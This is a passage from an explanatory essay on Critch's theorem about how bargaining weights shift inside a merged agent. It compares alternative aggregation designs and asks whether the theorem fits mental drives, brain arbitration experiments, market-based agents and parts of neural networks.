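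The bet on the cake fails because no single probability would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to half a cake each. If the chance of red is p, Alice expects 30p from the bet and Bob expects 30(1 − p). Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, so Alice prefers the bet only if p is above 2/3, and Bob prefers it only if p is below 1/3. Under any shared probability, the bet is worth a total of 30 and splitting the cake is worth 40.

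Some plans pass even though the parties disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks the chance of success is 90% but can't afford to risk the money. Barry puts the chance at only 30%, but he is rich enough not to mind the risk, so he provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. If Barry also put the chance at 90%, they would both still want the deal. They are sharing a risk that already exists, whereas Alice and Bob create a risk by betting.

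Gilboa and colleagues also proved that we can apply the shared-probability part of the test without knowing what anybody believes. Some shared probability supports the plan exactly when, for every weighted average of the parties' utilities, the plan raises that average in at least one possible situation. In the cake example, the equally weighted average is 15 under the bet, whether the cake is red or green, and 20 if the robot splits the cake. The bet never raises this average, so it fails the test.

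The test has a loophole. Gilboa and colleagues describe a project that pays Abigail well in one situation, Bart well in another, and both well in a third. Abigail is certain of the first situation and Bart is certain of the second, so they are betting against each other. But the project passes the test, because they would both want it if they thought the third situation likely.

Economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong close this loophole by considering only beliefs that lie between the parties' own. Gilboa and colleagues were reluctant to do this because once we know that some of the parties are wrong, all of them may be.

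### The case for letting them bet

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asked why society should stop two investors from betting if both know that they disagree only about the odds and nobody else is made worse off. Alice and Bob are in this position. They understand the bet and each other's beliefs, and each prefers the bet to half a cake, so overruling them is paternalistic.

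It can also make them refuse the merger. Suppose they will fight over the cake if they can't agree on a policy for the robot. A fight ruins some of the cake, so the winner gets 26 and the loser gets nothing. Each is 90% sure of winning.

| Outcome | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total under any shared forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bet on the tint | 27 | 27 | 30 |
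| Fight | 23.4 | 23.4 | 26 |

Both prefer the bet to a fight, and both prefer a fight to splitting the cake. If a rule forbids the bet, they will fight, even though fighting has the lowest total. Critch similarly worries that countries or companies that can't agree to share an AI system might fight over it.

The no-betting test is less strict than a ban on betting. The bet passes when compared with a fight, because if Alice and Bob both thought that red and green were equally likely and that the fight was evenly matched, each would expect 15 from the bet and 13 from the fight. The bet fails only when compared with splitting the cake.

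But a ban sometimes protects both parties. If each had a sure 22 to fall back on instead of a fight, they would still accept the bet, giving up a total of 44 for a total of 30.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* makes a more formal case against interference. Suppose Alice and Carol both think rain is 70% likely, and Bob and Dave both think it is 30% likely. Carol sells umbrellas, so she wants more money on dry days, and Dave sells ice cream, so he wants more on wet days. Carol agrees to pay Alice $10 if it rains, and Alice agrees to pay Carol $10 if it doesn't. Bob agrees to pay Dave $10 if it rains, and Dave agrees to pay Bob $10 if it doesn't.

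Neither deal depends on a disagreement, so a regulator should presumably allow each of them, and both on the same day. But everyone then ends up with the same money as if Alice had bet against Bob while Carol and Dave insured each other. If allowing two unrelated trades together requires allowing each on its own, the regulator has to allow Alice's bet against Bob. The paper proves that only a policy of allowing every trade meets all these conditions.

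A supporter of the no-betting test can deny that both deals should be allowed together, since no single chance of rain makes both Alice and Bob want the combined deal. This reply is awkward because the regulator then objects to two harmless deals only when they happen together.

For a merger, the dispute is about whether the parties want efficiency by their own beliefs or by the true probabilities, because they often can't have both. Blume and colleagues considered risk-averse people who share a resource like the flour. They proved that if two of them disagree about the chance of some history, no division that gives both a share can be efficient in both senses, whatever the true probabilities are. Each of the following designs gives up some efficiency by the parties' own beliefs in the hope of getting more by the true probabilities.

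### Sharing information before the merger

Critch distinguishes preferences, which we should try to leave as they are, from beliefs, which people can improve by telling each other what they know. Critch would like the institutions that jointly control an AI system to have ways of sharing information, perhaps with a small payment to those that started with more.

Suppose Alice expects a red cake because she saw the baker add beetroot. If she tells Bob, he may expect red too. They would then agree to split the cake, and its color would no longer change the weights.

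Alice gives up 7 by telling Bob, because she expected 27 from the bet and now gets 20, so she might keep quiet unless the agreement compensates her. Talking also takes time, and Filan pointed out that some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as a podcast guest's sense of what they are like in conversation. If Alice and Bob still disagree after sharing everything, because they started from different priors, the weights will still move. The clear advantage of sharing information over the other designs is that the robot doesn't have to overrule anyone.

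### One forecast with fixed utility weights

The parties could instead combine their beliefs into one forecast for the robot and keep the weights on their utilities fixed. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) showed that this is justified if a group must follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the choice depends on events to which all the members assign the same probabilities. If Alice and Bob agree about a coin but not about the tint, the group must follow their shared preferences between gambles on the coin, but it can ignore their shared preference for the bet on the tint.

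The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its forecast is a weighted average of their forecasts. The two sets of weights can differ, so the group can trust Alice's forecasts more than Bob's and still care equally about what each wants. Mori reached a similar result by letting each person decide matters that affect only that person, but only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Kurata and Nakamura proposed a different restriction, under which the group respects unanimity when its members want the same things, even if they disagree about the facts.

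The simplest way to combine forecasts is linear averaging, which multiplies each probability by its forecaster's weight and adds the results. Logarithmic averaging raises each probability to the power of its forecaster's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to sum to one.

The earlier learners, Alice and Bob, know that a coin lands heads either 70% or 50% of the time. Alice gives the 70% rate a probability of 0.7, and Bob gives it 0.3. With equal weights, linear and logarithmic averaging both give it 0.5. If the coin lands heads and the robot updates this average, the probability rises to 0.583. If Alice and Bob instead update separately and the robot then averages their answers, linear averaging gives 0.570 and logarithmic averaging gives 0.583.

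Logarithmic averaging gives the same answer in either order here because Alice and Bob agree on how likely heads is with each coin. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) showed that linear averaging also gives the same answer in either order if everyone had given the new information the same probability. Alice had given heads 64% and Bob 56%, so they don't meet that condition.

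If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the robot learns this along with Alice and Bob. Its forecast of heads rises from 60% to 70%, while its utility weights stay equal. Under Critch's rule, the same tosses would give Alice 70% of the weight.

A robot can improve its forecast even if Alice and Bob never learn. Suppose Alice always gives heads a 70% chance and Bob always gives it 50%. Before the first toss, the robot averages their probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses, and from then on it updates this average by Bayes' rule. In the table, 70% of the tosses are heads.

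| Tosses so far | Robot's forecast of heads | Alice's utility weight, pooled beliefs | Alice's effective weight, Critch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 64% | 50% | 69% |
| 50 | 69.7% | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 50% | 99.97% |

Critch's imaginary coin determines both whose beliefs are true and whose wishes count, so the same likelihood ratio changes both the forecast and the effective weight. If a robot has pooled beliefs instead, evidence about the coin changes how much it trusts Alice's forecasts but not how much it cares about her wishes.

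This works only if the robot averages the complete forecasts once and then updates. If it took a new linear average of 70% and 50% before every toss, its forecast would stay at 60%. Logarithmic averaging of the two complete forecasts has the same problem and gives about 60.4% on every toss.

Under pooling, Alice and Bob give up bets they both want, such as the one on the cake's tint. Each must also accept decisions based partly on the other's mistakes. If Bob wrongly thinks a cake is stale, a robot with pooled beliefs may withhold a slice that Alice would have enjoyed. Under Critch's rule, the robot would judge her slice by her beliefs alone.

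Averaging can also lose information, as Mongin showed with the urn of black and white balls. Suppose Alice and Bob each privately draw a white ball, and so each puts the chance of an even number of white balls at 10%. Any average of their answers is also 10%. But only someone who drew white gives that answer, so an observer who hears it from both can infer that they drew two white balls.

The 2004 theorem has the same problem. Alice and Bob give the same probability to an even number, so the group must follow their shared preference for betting on an odd number, and it will lose. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects more generally that the group may have to follow a preference that everyone would drop after pooling their private information. The paper adds that a planner who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition can already identify that information. In the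 urn example, Alice gives zero probability to every outcome in which she drew a black ball. This is another reason for the parties to share information before they average anything.

### Floors under the weights

A more modest design keeps Critch's rule but sets a minimum for each subagent's effective weight. How much this protects a subagent depends on what the merged agent is dividing.

With a single cake, a floor of 0.3 doesn't help Bob. After a red tint, Alice has a weight of 0.7, so giving her the whole cake scores 21 and splitting it scores 20. A floor of 0.4 makes the robot split the cake, which cancels the bet. With flour, the effect is more gradual. A floor of 0.1 guarantees Bob 10% of the flour if he and Alice have logarithmic utility, and 37% if their relative risk aversion is 4.

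In the example with two cakes, a red first cake would normally reduce Bob's weight to 0.1, and the robot would then split a green second cake. Suppose a floor raises his weight to 0.2. If the second cake is green, his weight rises to 0.69 and he gets all of it. The robot divides the second cake as it would if the weights were reset to equality after the first. Before the robot sees either cake, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the second cake with this floor and 27.9 without it.

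Blume and colleagues give an argument for floors. They proved that if people are equally patient, a division that is efficient by the true probabilities never lets the share of anyone who gets one shrink towards zero. A floor prevents such shrinking, but it doesn't make the division efficient in that sense, because shares above the floor can still follow mistaken forecasts.

A floor also differs from the minimum weights that keep a subagent from leaving, because it protects even a subagent with no alternative, whereas those weights depend on what the subagent could get elsewhere. Pitis's historical discounting has an effect similar to a floor's, because it keeps mixing some of the initial weights back in.

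### Limits on what the agent can bet on

The parties could also forbid the robot to use certain observations. Blume and colleagues proved that if a division is efficient by the true probabilities, nobody's share depends on events that don't change anyone's own supply. If the daily coin toss doesn't affect Alice and Bob's supply of flour, the robot should ignore the toss when it divides the flour. They would then get equal shares every day, and Bob would not lose any flour because of his bad forecasts.

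Under one possible rule, the robot may use an observation, such as the tint of a cake, only if at least one party would use it if they were the robot's sole owner. Neither Alice nor Bob would, so this rule excludes the tint. If Bob were allergic to walnuts, the robot could check for them.

But Alice and Bob could also bet on the walnuts, and the robot would have to tell such a bet from a precaution. Duffie sees the same difficulty in financial markets, where enforcement agencies would have to distinguish bets from trades that reduce risk. An article on Duffie's paper explains that checking each customer's motives would slow trading so much that people might be less able to manage their risks (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015).

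Blume and colleagues simulated several restrictions on financial markets, including borrowing limits and transaction costs. They judged the results by whether everyone gained under the true probabilities, how the worst-off person did, and a weighted sum of utilities. Some restrictions did better than unrestricted trade across much of the range of beliefs and true probabilities they considered.

No restriction on trade is best for all possible true probabilities. In their simplest example, two people have logarithmic utility, and one gives an outcome a 60% probability while the other gives it 40%. If they trade freely, each gets 60% of the goods in the outcome they think likelier and 40% in the other. An even split is better for both only if the true probability is between about 45% and 55%. If it is 60%, the person who forecast 60% does better by trading freely. Whoever imposes the restriction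 has no special knowledge of the true probability either, so the case for it depends on how wide a range of probabilities it works for.

### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

Another idea is to replace the weighted sum with the product of the parties' gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution, or with their geometric mean, which ranks plans the same way. The product is zero if any party gains nothing, so it seems to protect the loser.

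Whether it does depends on when the robot calculates the product. Suppose Alice and Bob each get nothing if they fail to agree. If the robot multiplies what they each expect at the time of the merger, the bet on the tint scores 27 × 27 = 729 and splitting the cake scores 20 × 20 = 400, so the robot chooses the bet. A policy that maximises this product is Pareto optimal, so Critch's theorem applies to it and the effective weights shift as before.

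If the robot instead recalculates the product after it sees the tint, splitting the cake scores 400 and giving it all to one person scores 0. So the robot always splits the cake, and Alice and Bob miss out on a bet they both wanted.

Recalculating the product can also make the robot inconsistent. Suppose the cake is too small to divide. As with Mara's two full days, an agent that multiplies utilities prefers tossing a coin for the cake to giving it to either person outright. So the robot tosses a coin, and Alice wins. If it then recalculates, the product from giving her the cake is 0, so it tosses again and never gives anyone the cake. It can avoid this by remembering the first toss and sticking to its plan, but a robot that sticks to the plan it chose at the merger also has to honour the bet on the tint.

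Pitis explains that, unlike Harsanyi's rule, such rules add up a non-linear function of each party's utility, such as its square root, and that some theorems support doing this. The function doesn't change how a party ranks its own options, but averaging the transformed numbers over a gamble no longer gives the right answers. A merged agent that uses such a rule must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's conditions.

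A merged agent that gives up Pareto indifference can still maximise expected utility, for example by scoring each outcome by the logarithm of the product and maximising the expected score. But it would override some of its subagents' shared judgements about gambles, even when they agree on every probability. In the example with four Saturdays, both of Mara's drives are indifferent between a toss between the two full days and a toss between the half-and-half day and dawdling. This agent would strongly prefer the second toss, because each full day gives one of the drives nothing.

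## Whether drives in a mind or parts of a network fit the theorem

Critch proved the theorem for parties who write down their beliefs and utilities, read each other's, and then build a machine. Mara's drives and the parts of a neural network do nothing like this. The theorem might still describe them roughly, but each assumption that fails changes how the weights move.

### Drives that share one memory

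Mara's drives all rely on what she sees and remembers, so they may also share the same forecast of whether she will wake up fresh. If so, no observation would shift their relative weights, even if their goals always conflicted, though a difference in patience still could.

It's hard to tell from behaviour whether drives have beliefs of their own. Someone who sets a 5 a.m. alarm and then silences it may have changed their forecast of how an early start will feel, or they may have kept the same forecast but come to care more about sleep.

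Hunger raises the same problem. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, mice that needed food more spent more time eating and less time with other mice. Well-fed mice did the same when the experimenters switched on neurons that signal hunger. This shift did not require any drive to make better predictions. A utility function with fixed weights would produce the same behaviour if it assigned food a higher value when the mouse is hungry.

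The answer also depends on how finely we divide the mind. Ngo defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with one another. If we require a lot of consistency, we get many small subagents, each concerned with perhaps a single object, while a looser requirement allows a subagent to be as large as an ideology.

### Drives that can't read each other

The theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and have finished learning from them, an assumption Critch calls critical. If Alice learns only during the negotiation that Bob is eager to bet on a green cake, his eagerness is evidence that the cake is green. She should then lower her 90% forecast that it is red, and she may no longer want the bet.

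Drives that can't read each other could miss bets that both would welcome, and the weights would then move less than efficiency requires. They could also accept bets that they would have refused if they had known more about each other, so that the shift in weights would reflect their ignorance.

### Drives that forget

Brains may not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Many models of learning use a running average in which old errors gradually lose their weight. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, for example, several learners share control of one agent's choices, and each learner's share depends on a running average of its squared prediction errors.

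Suppose Alice and Bob's robot forgets in a similar way. After each coin toss, it keeps 90% of the log of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, then adds the usual step for that toss. Alice still correctly gives heads a 70% chance, and Bob still gives it 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio typically reaches 61 to 1 after 50 tosses and keeps growing. With forgetting, the log of the ratio levels off at an average of 0.82 (the average step of 0.082 divided by the 0.1 forgotten), or a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Bob's weight is larger than Alice's about 18% of the time.

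Forgetting protects Bob, but it also wears away the initial weights set by the bargain. After 22 tosses, less than a tenth of their effect on the log of the ratio is left, so an initial weight of 0.9 soon gives little more influence than one of 0.5. Pitis's historical discounting avoids this problem because it keeps mixing the initial weights back in.

### Drives that cause what they forecast

The theorem also needs a clear boundary between the agent and the world. Suppose Mara's rest drive keeps her up late on Friday, and she wakes up tired. If staying up counts as one of the merged agent's actions, both drives can take it into account. If both then expect her to be tired, her tiredness barely changes their weights.

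But if the model leaves out the late night, the rest drive gets credit for giving "tired" a 70% chance, compared with the work drive's 20%. The weight ratio then shifts towards rest by a factor of 3.5, even though the rest drive itself caused the outcome it bet on.

This problem is stranger for a machine that somebody can copy or simulate. Critch warned that the parties might unwittingly give such a machine a policy that leaves it open to extortion. In 2017, Critch knew of no version of the step-by-step planning rule for an agent that is part of its own environment.

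Nothing obvious holds Mara's drives to an agreement they made on Friday, either. The rest drive can't leave, but it can spoil a day of work by making her daydream. If the work drive has to make concessions to prevent this, the rest drive may keep a share of Saturday no matter how bad its forecasts are, much like the trader who threatens to leave the market.

### How brains share control between forecasters

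Neuroscientists have found something that resembles the theorem's shifting weights. The brain seems to have a habit system, which repeats actions that have been rewarded, and a goal-directed system, which plans by predicting what each action would lead to. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* proposed that when the two disagree, the brain gives control to the one it judges more accurate.

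Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty tested this kind of account in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (2014). According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, people lay in a brain scanner and moved through a series of rooms on a screen, turning left or right twice. They kept only the coins in the last room. In some rounds, the experimenters told them that they could exchange only one colour of coin for money, so they often had to plan a new route. In other rounds every colour counted, and habit was more useful. The experimenters also varied how likely each turn was to lead to a particular room.

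The model that best explained people's choices included an arbitrator that compared each system's predictions with what happened and gave more control to the more reliable system. Activity in two regions at the front of the brain tracked how reliable each system was and how the two compared. The arbitrator seemed to work mainly by adjusting the habit system. O'Doherty suggested that habit might be the default and that the arbitrator restrains it when planning is needed.

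The same group repeated and extended the work in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019), studying 24 adults and scanning 22 of them. Each choice led to one of two outcomes, with probabilities of 90% and 10% in the predictable condition and 50% each in the unpredictable one. The second choice in each round had either two or four options.

Kim and colleagues again found the reliability signals in the prefrontal cortex. People relied more on habit when the results of their choices were unpredictable. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they planned more when they had more options, but they fell back on habit when the task was both complicated and unpredictable. The best of 117 versions of the model used both complexity and reliability to divide control between habit and planning. Under Critch's rule, the number of options has no direct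 effect on the weights.

Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* that monkeys also shift control between ways of learning. The monkeys chose between two pictures on opposite sides of a screen, in blocks of 80 trials. In some blocks the chance of a reward depended on the picture and in others on the side, and the better option changed without warning partway through. Models with shifting weights on picture-based and side-based learning explained the monkeys' choices better than models with fixed weights.

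But the shift didn't follow the theorem's rule. The best measure of a system's reliability was how much reward it predicted from the option the monkey chose, not the size of its past errors. In principle, a system that predicts too much reward could gain control this way until enough smaller rewards lowered its predictions. Overestimating reward gives no such advantage under Critch's rule, because a party gains weight only by assigning a high probability to what the robot then observes.

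The researchers had damaged the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, in four of the monkeys. When the reward might depend on either the picture or the side, Woo and colleagues found no significant difference in how fast these monkeys' weights moved towards the correct system and towards the incorrect one.

People also divide control between what they learn for themselves and what they learn from others. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* found that people favour whichever is more reliable, though to differing degrees. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found that the brain activity involved partly overlapped with the region Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty had identified.

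This is good evidence that brains tend to give control to the better predictor, but the competing systems all predict the same rewards. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* says that its two systems estimate the same values but may make different kinds of errors. If Alice and Bob had the same utility function, Critch's rule would simply average their forecasts, with more weight on whoever had predicted better. Neither person's wishes would count for more or less as a result. So the experiments show weight moving between forecasters rather than between values, and they fit equally well with a brain that pools its forecasts and keeps its utility weights fixed.

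Fear is a closer example of weight shifting between values. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes a proposal by Mahajan and colleagues in which surprising outcomes give more weight to a fear system that makes an animal withdraw. As the animal learns what to expect, control returns to the system that learns from the results of the animal's actions. But the fear system gains weight because outcomes are uncertain, not because it predicted them better.

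Much less is known about how the brain chooses between needs such as food, safety and company. *Balancing acts* describes this choice as a fundamental challenge. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* considers Aristotle's question of whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and water, and notes that earlier work hadn't studied how the two needs conflict from moment to moment.

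To test the theorem directly, an experimenter would need two drives with different goals and different forecasts about something irrelevant to both goals, like the color of the cake. If the theorem holds, the animal's choices should shift towards the goal of whichever drive predicted that fact better. It would be hard to show that a forecast belongs to one drive, such as hunger, and not to the whole animal.

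### Agents built from markets, auctions and votes

An engineer could build an agent that fits the theorem better than a brain does. In 2025 Ngo sketched one whose subagents use three procedures. They trade in a prediction market, where shares pay out if an event happens, so prices act as joint forecasts. They bid in auctions for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns, so a sensible subagent never bids more than it expects to earn. They vote on what to value, because no later event can reveal the right values.

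Ngo preferred such procedures to a complete policy because real bargainers can't foresee every situation they will face. He suggested voting by random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose Alice has 60% of the votes and Bob has 40%. If each votes to have the whole cake, Alice expects 0.6 × 30 = 18 and Bob expects 0.4 × 30 = 12. If both vote to split it, each gets 20.

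They therefore have a reason to compromise, but each also has a reason to cheat. If Bob votes to split the cake and Alice secretly votes to have all of it, she expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Ngo pointed out that subagents may also start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

Whether the weights shift in such an agent depends on how winners in the prediction market can spend their profits. If they can spend them in the auctions, good forecasters gain control of the agent's actions, much as they do under Critch's rule. If they can't spend them in the auctions or on votes, good forecasts make the prices more accurate without giving the forecaster more say over values.

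Ngo saw Critch's theorem as evidence that subagents who bargain over procedures would tend to end up with some kind of prediction market. He described the whole proposal as vague and tentative.

### Parts of a neural network

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Ngo, Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor studied the narrower question of when every part of a network gains from joining the others. A part's utilities are its log probabilities, and it gains if their average is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

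Suppose two parts of a language model predict the next word. Both give "tea" a 90% chance. The first gives "coffee" 9% and "water" 1%, while the second gives "coffee" 1% and "water" 9%. The table shows the result of combining their predictions with equal weights.

| Probabilities in use | Tea | Coffee | Water | First part's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part's own | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 |
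| Linear average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic average | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | −0.318 |

The second part's results are the same, so both parts gain from logarithmic averaging and lose from linear averaging. Logarithmic averaging heavily penalises a word if either part gives it a low probability, which leaves more probability for the word that both parts rate highly. It also suits neural networks, because many of them add raw scores for each word before converting the totals to probabilities, which is the same as logarithmic averaging.

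Lee, Kondor and Ngo proved that linear averaging can never make some parts better off without harming another, however many outcomes there are. Logarithmic averaging can benefit every part if there are at least three outcomes, but for some groups of parts, no choice of weights benefits them all. A part can also gain while one of its own smaller parts loses, as a company might gain from a merger that harms one of its departments.

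They also studied what happens when further training changes the weights. If training increases the weight on a friendly persona but has to keep the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, it must offset the change by reducing the weight on similar personas or increasing it on an opposing one. Weights in a network could therefore change because of a constraint on training, even if no part has predicted anything better than another.

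None of this measures drift in a trained model. The theory covers a single step and doesn't require that the parts be identifiable in a real network. Because it represents a part's beliefs and desires as the same thing, it also can't distinguish a part whose beliefs are accurate from one whose desires are satisfied. Desai and colleagues' frozen-lake agent did shift its weights, but they had programmed it to plan that way.

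To measure how bargaining weights drift in a trained network, researchers would first have to find parts with different goals and different forecasts, and such parts may not exist. If training gives the network a single model of the world that all its parts use, the parts can still compete, but their beliefs won't shift the bargaining weights.

### Gaining weight without better judgement

The theorem takes stated beliefs as given, so the parties have a reason to lie. Suppose Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red but says 50%. If the initial weights are equal and the cake is red, her effective weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, and she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36, just enough for the robot to split the cake.

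Based on her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects only 18, so he would rather split the cake whatever its colour, and he might demand a larger initial weight. So the lie works best if they settle the initial weights before they state their beliefs. Critch noted that parties might also exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or misreport their beliefs to make the robot's decisions seem to matter more to them.

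A party can gain weight by keeping quiet as well as by lying. If Alice knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and tells Bob, and he believes her, their forecasts will match and their weights will stay equal. If she says nothing and Bob keeps forecasting 50%, her weight will typically be 61 times his after 50 tosses. Besides trading weight for information, Critch suggested having each party state its belief as a function of the other's, and then looking for a pair of beliefs that satisfies both functions. There may be several such pairs, and it isn't clear which to choose.

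A subagent could also steer the merged agent towards situations that the subagent predicts well. Suppose the robot walks to the bakery every morning, either through the park or along the river, and looks for ducks. On either route, it sees ducks 80% of the time. Alice knows the park, so she forecasts the correct 80% there but 50% by the river. Bob knows the river, and his forecasts are the reverse.

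Overall, they are equally good forecasters. In the park, each sighting multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each morning without ducks multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The log of the ratio therefore rises by an average of 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 per walk. By the river, it falls by the same amount. The table shows the typical result of 20 walks if Alice and Bob start with equal weights.

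| Walks through the park | Walks by the river | Alice's weight to Bob's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 47 to 1 |

If Alice can secretly influence the route, she can gain nearly all the weight without being a better forecaster than Bob. Suppose she is certain that the robot will walk through the park, because she has arranged it, while Bob thinks the two routes are equally likely. If she got credit for predicting the route, her weight relative to Bob's would double every day, growing by a factor of about a million over 20 days. The theorem removes that factor by making its probabilities conditional on the robot's actions, but the 47 to 1 ratio remains because the route still determines which of their forecasts the robot tests.

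Alice would have trouble planning this if she trusted her own forecasts. She would expect the log of the ratio of her weight to Bob's to rise by 0.193 per walk in the park and by 0.223 per walk by the river, where she thinks Bob badly overestimates the ducks. So she would steer towards the river and lose bargaining weight. To steer well, she has to suspect that Bob knows the river better than she does, and in that case she should have changed her forecast before the merger.

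A drive might still come to control a person's behavior without planning to. Suppose Mara's work drive is good at predicting what happens at the library, and her rest drive is good at predicting what happens at parties. If the work drive starts with slightly more weight, Mara goes to the library, where the work drive predicts better and gains more weight. The rest drive could be right about every party and still gain no weight, because Mara wouldn't go to one.
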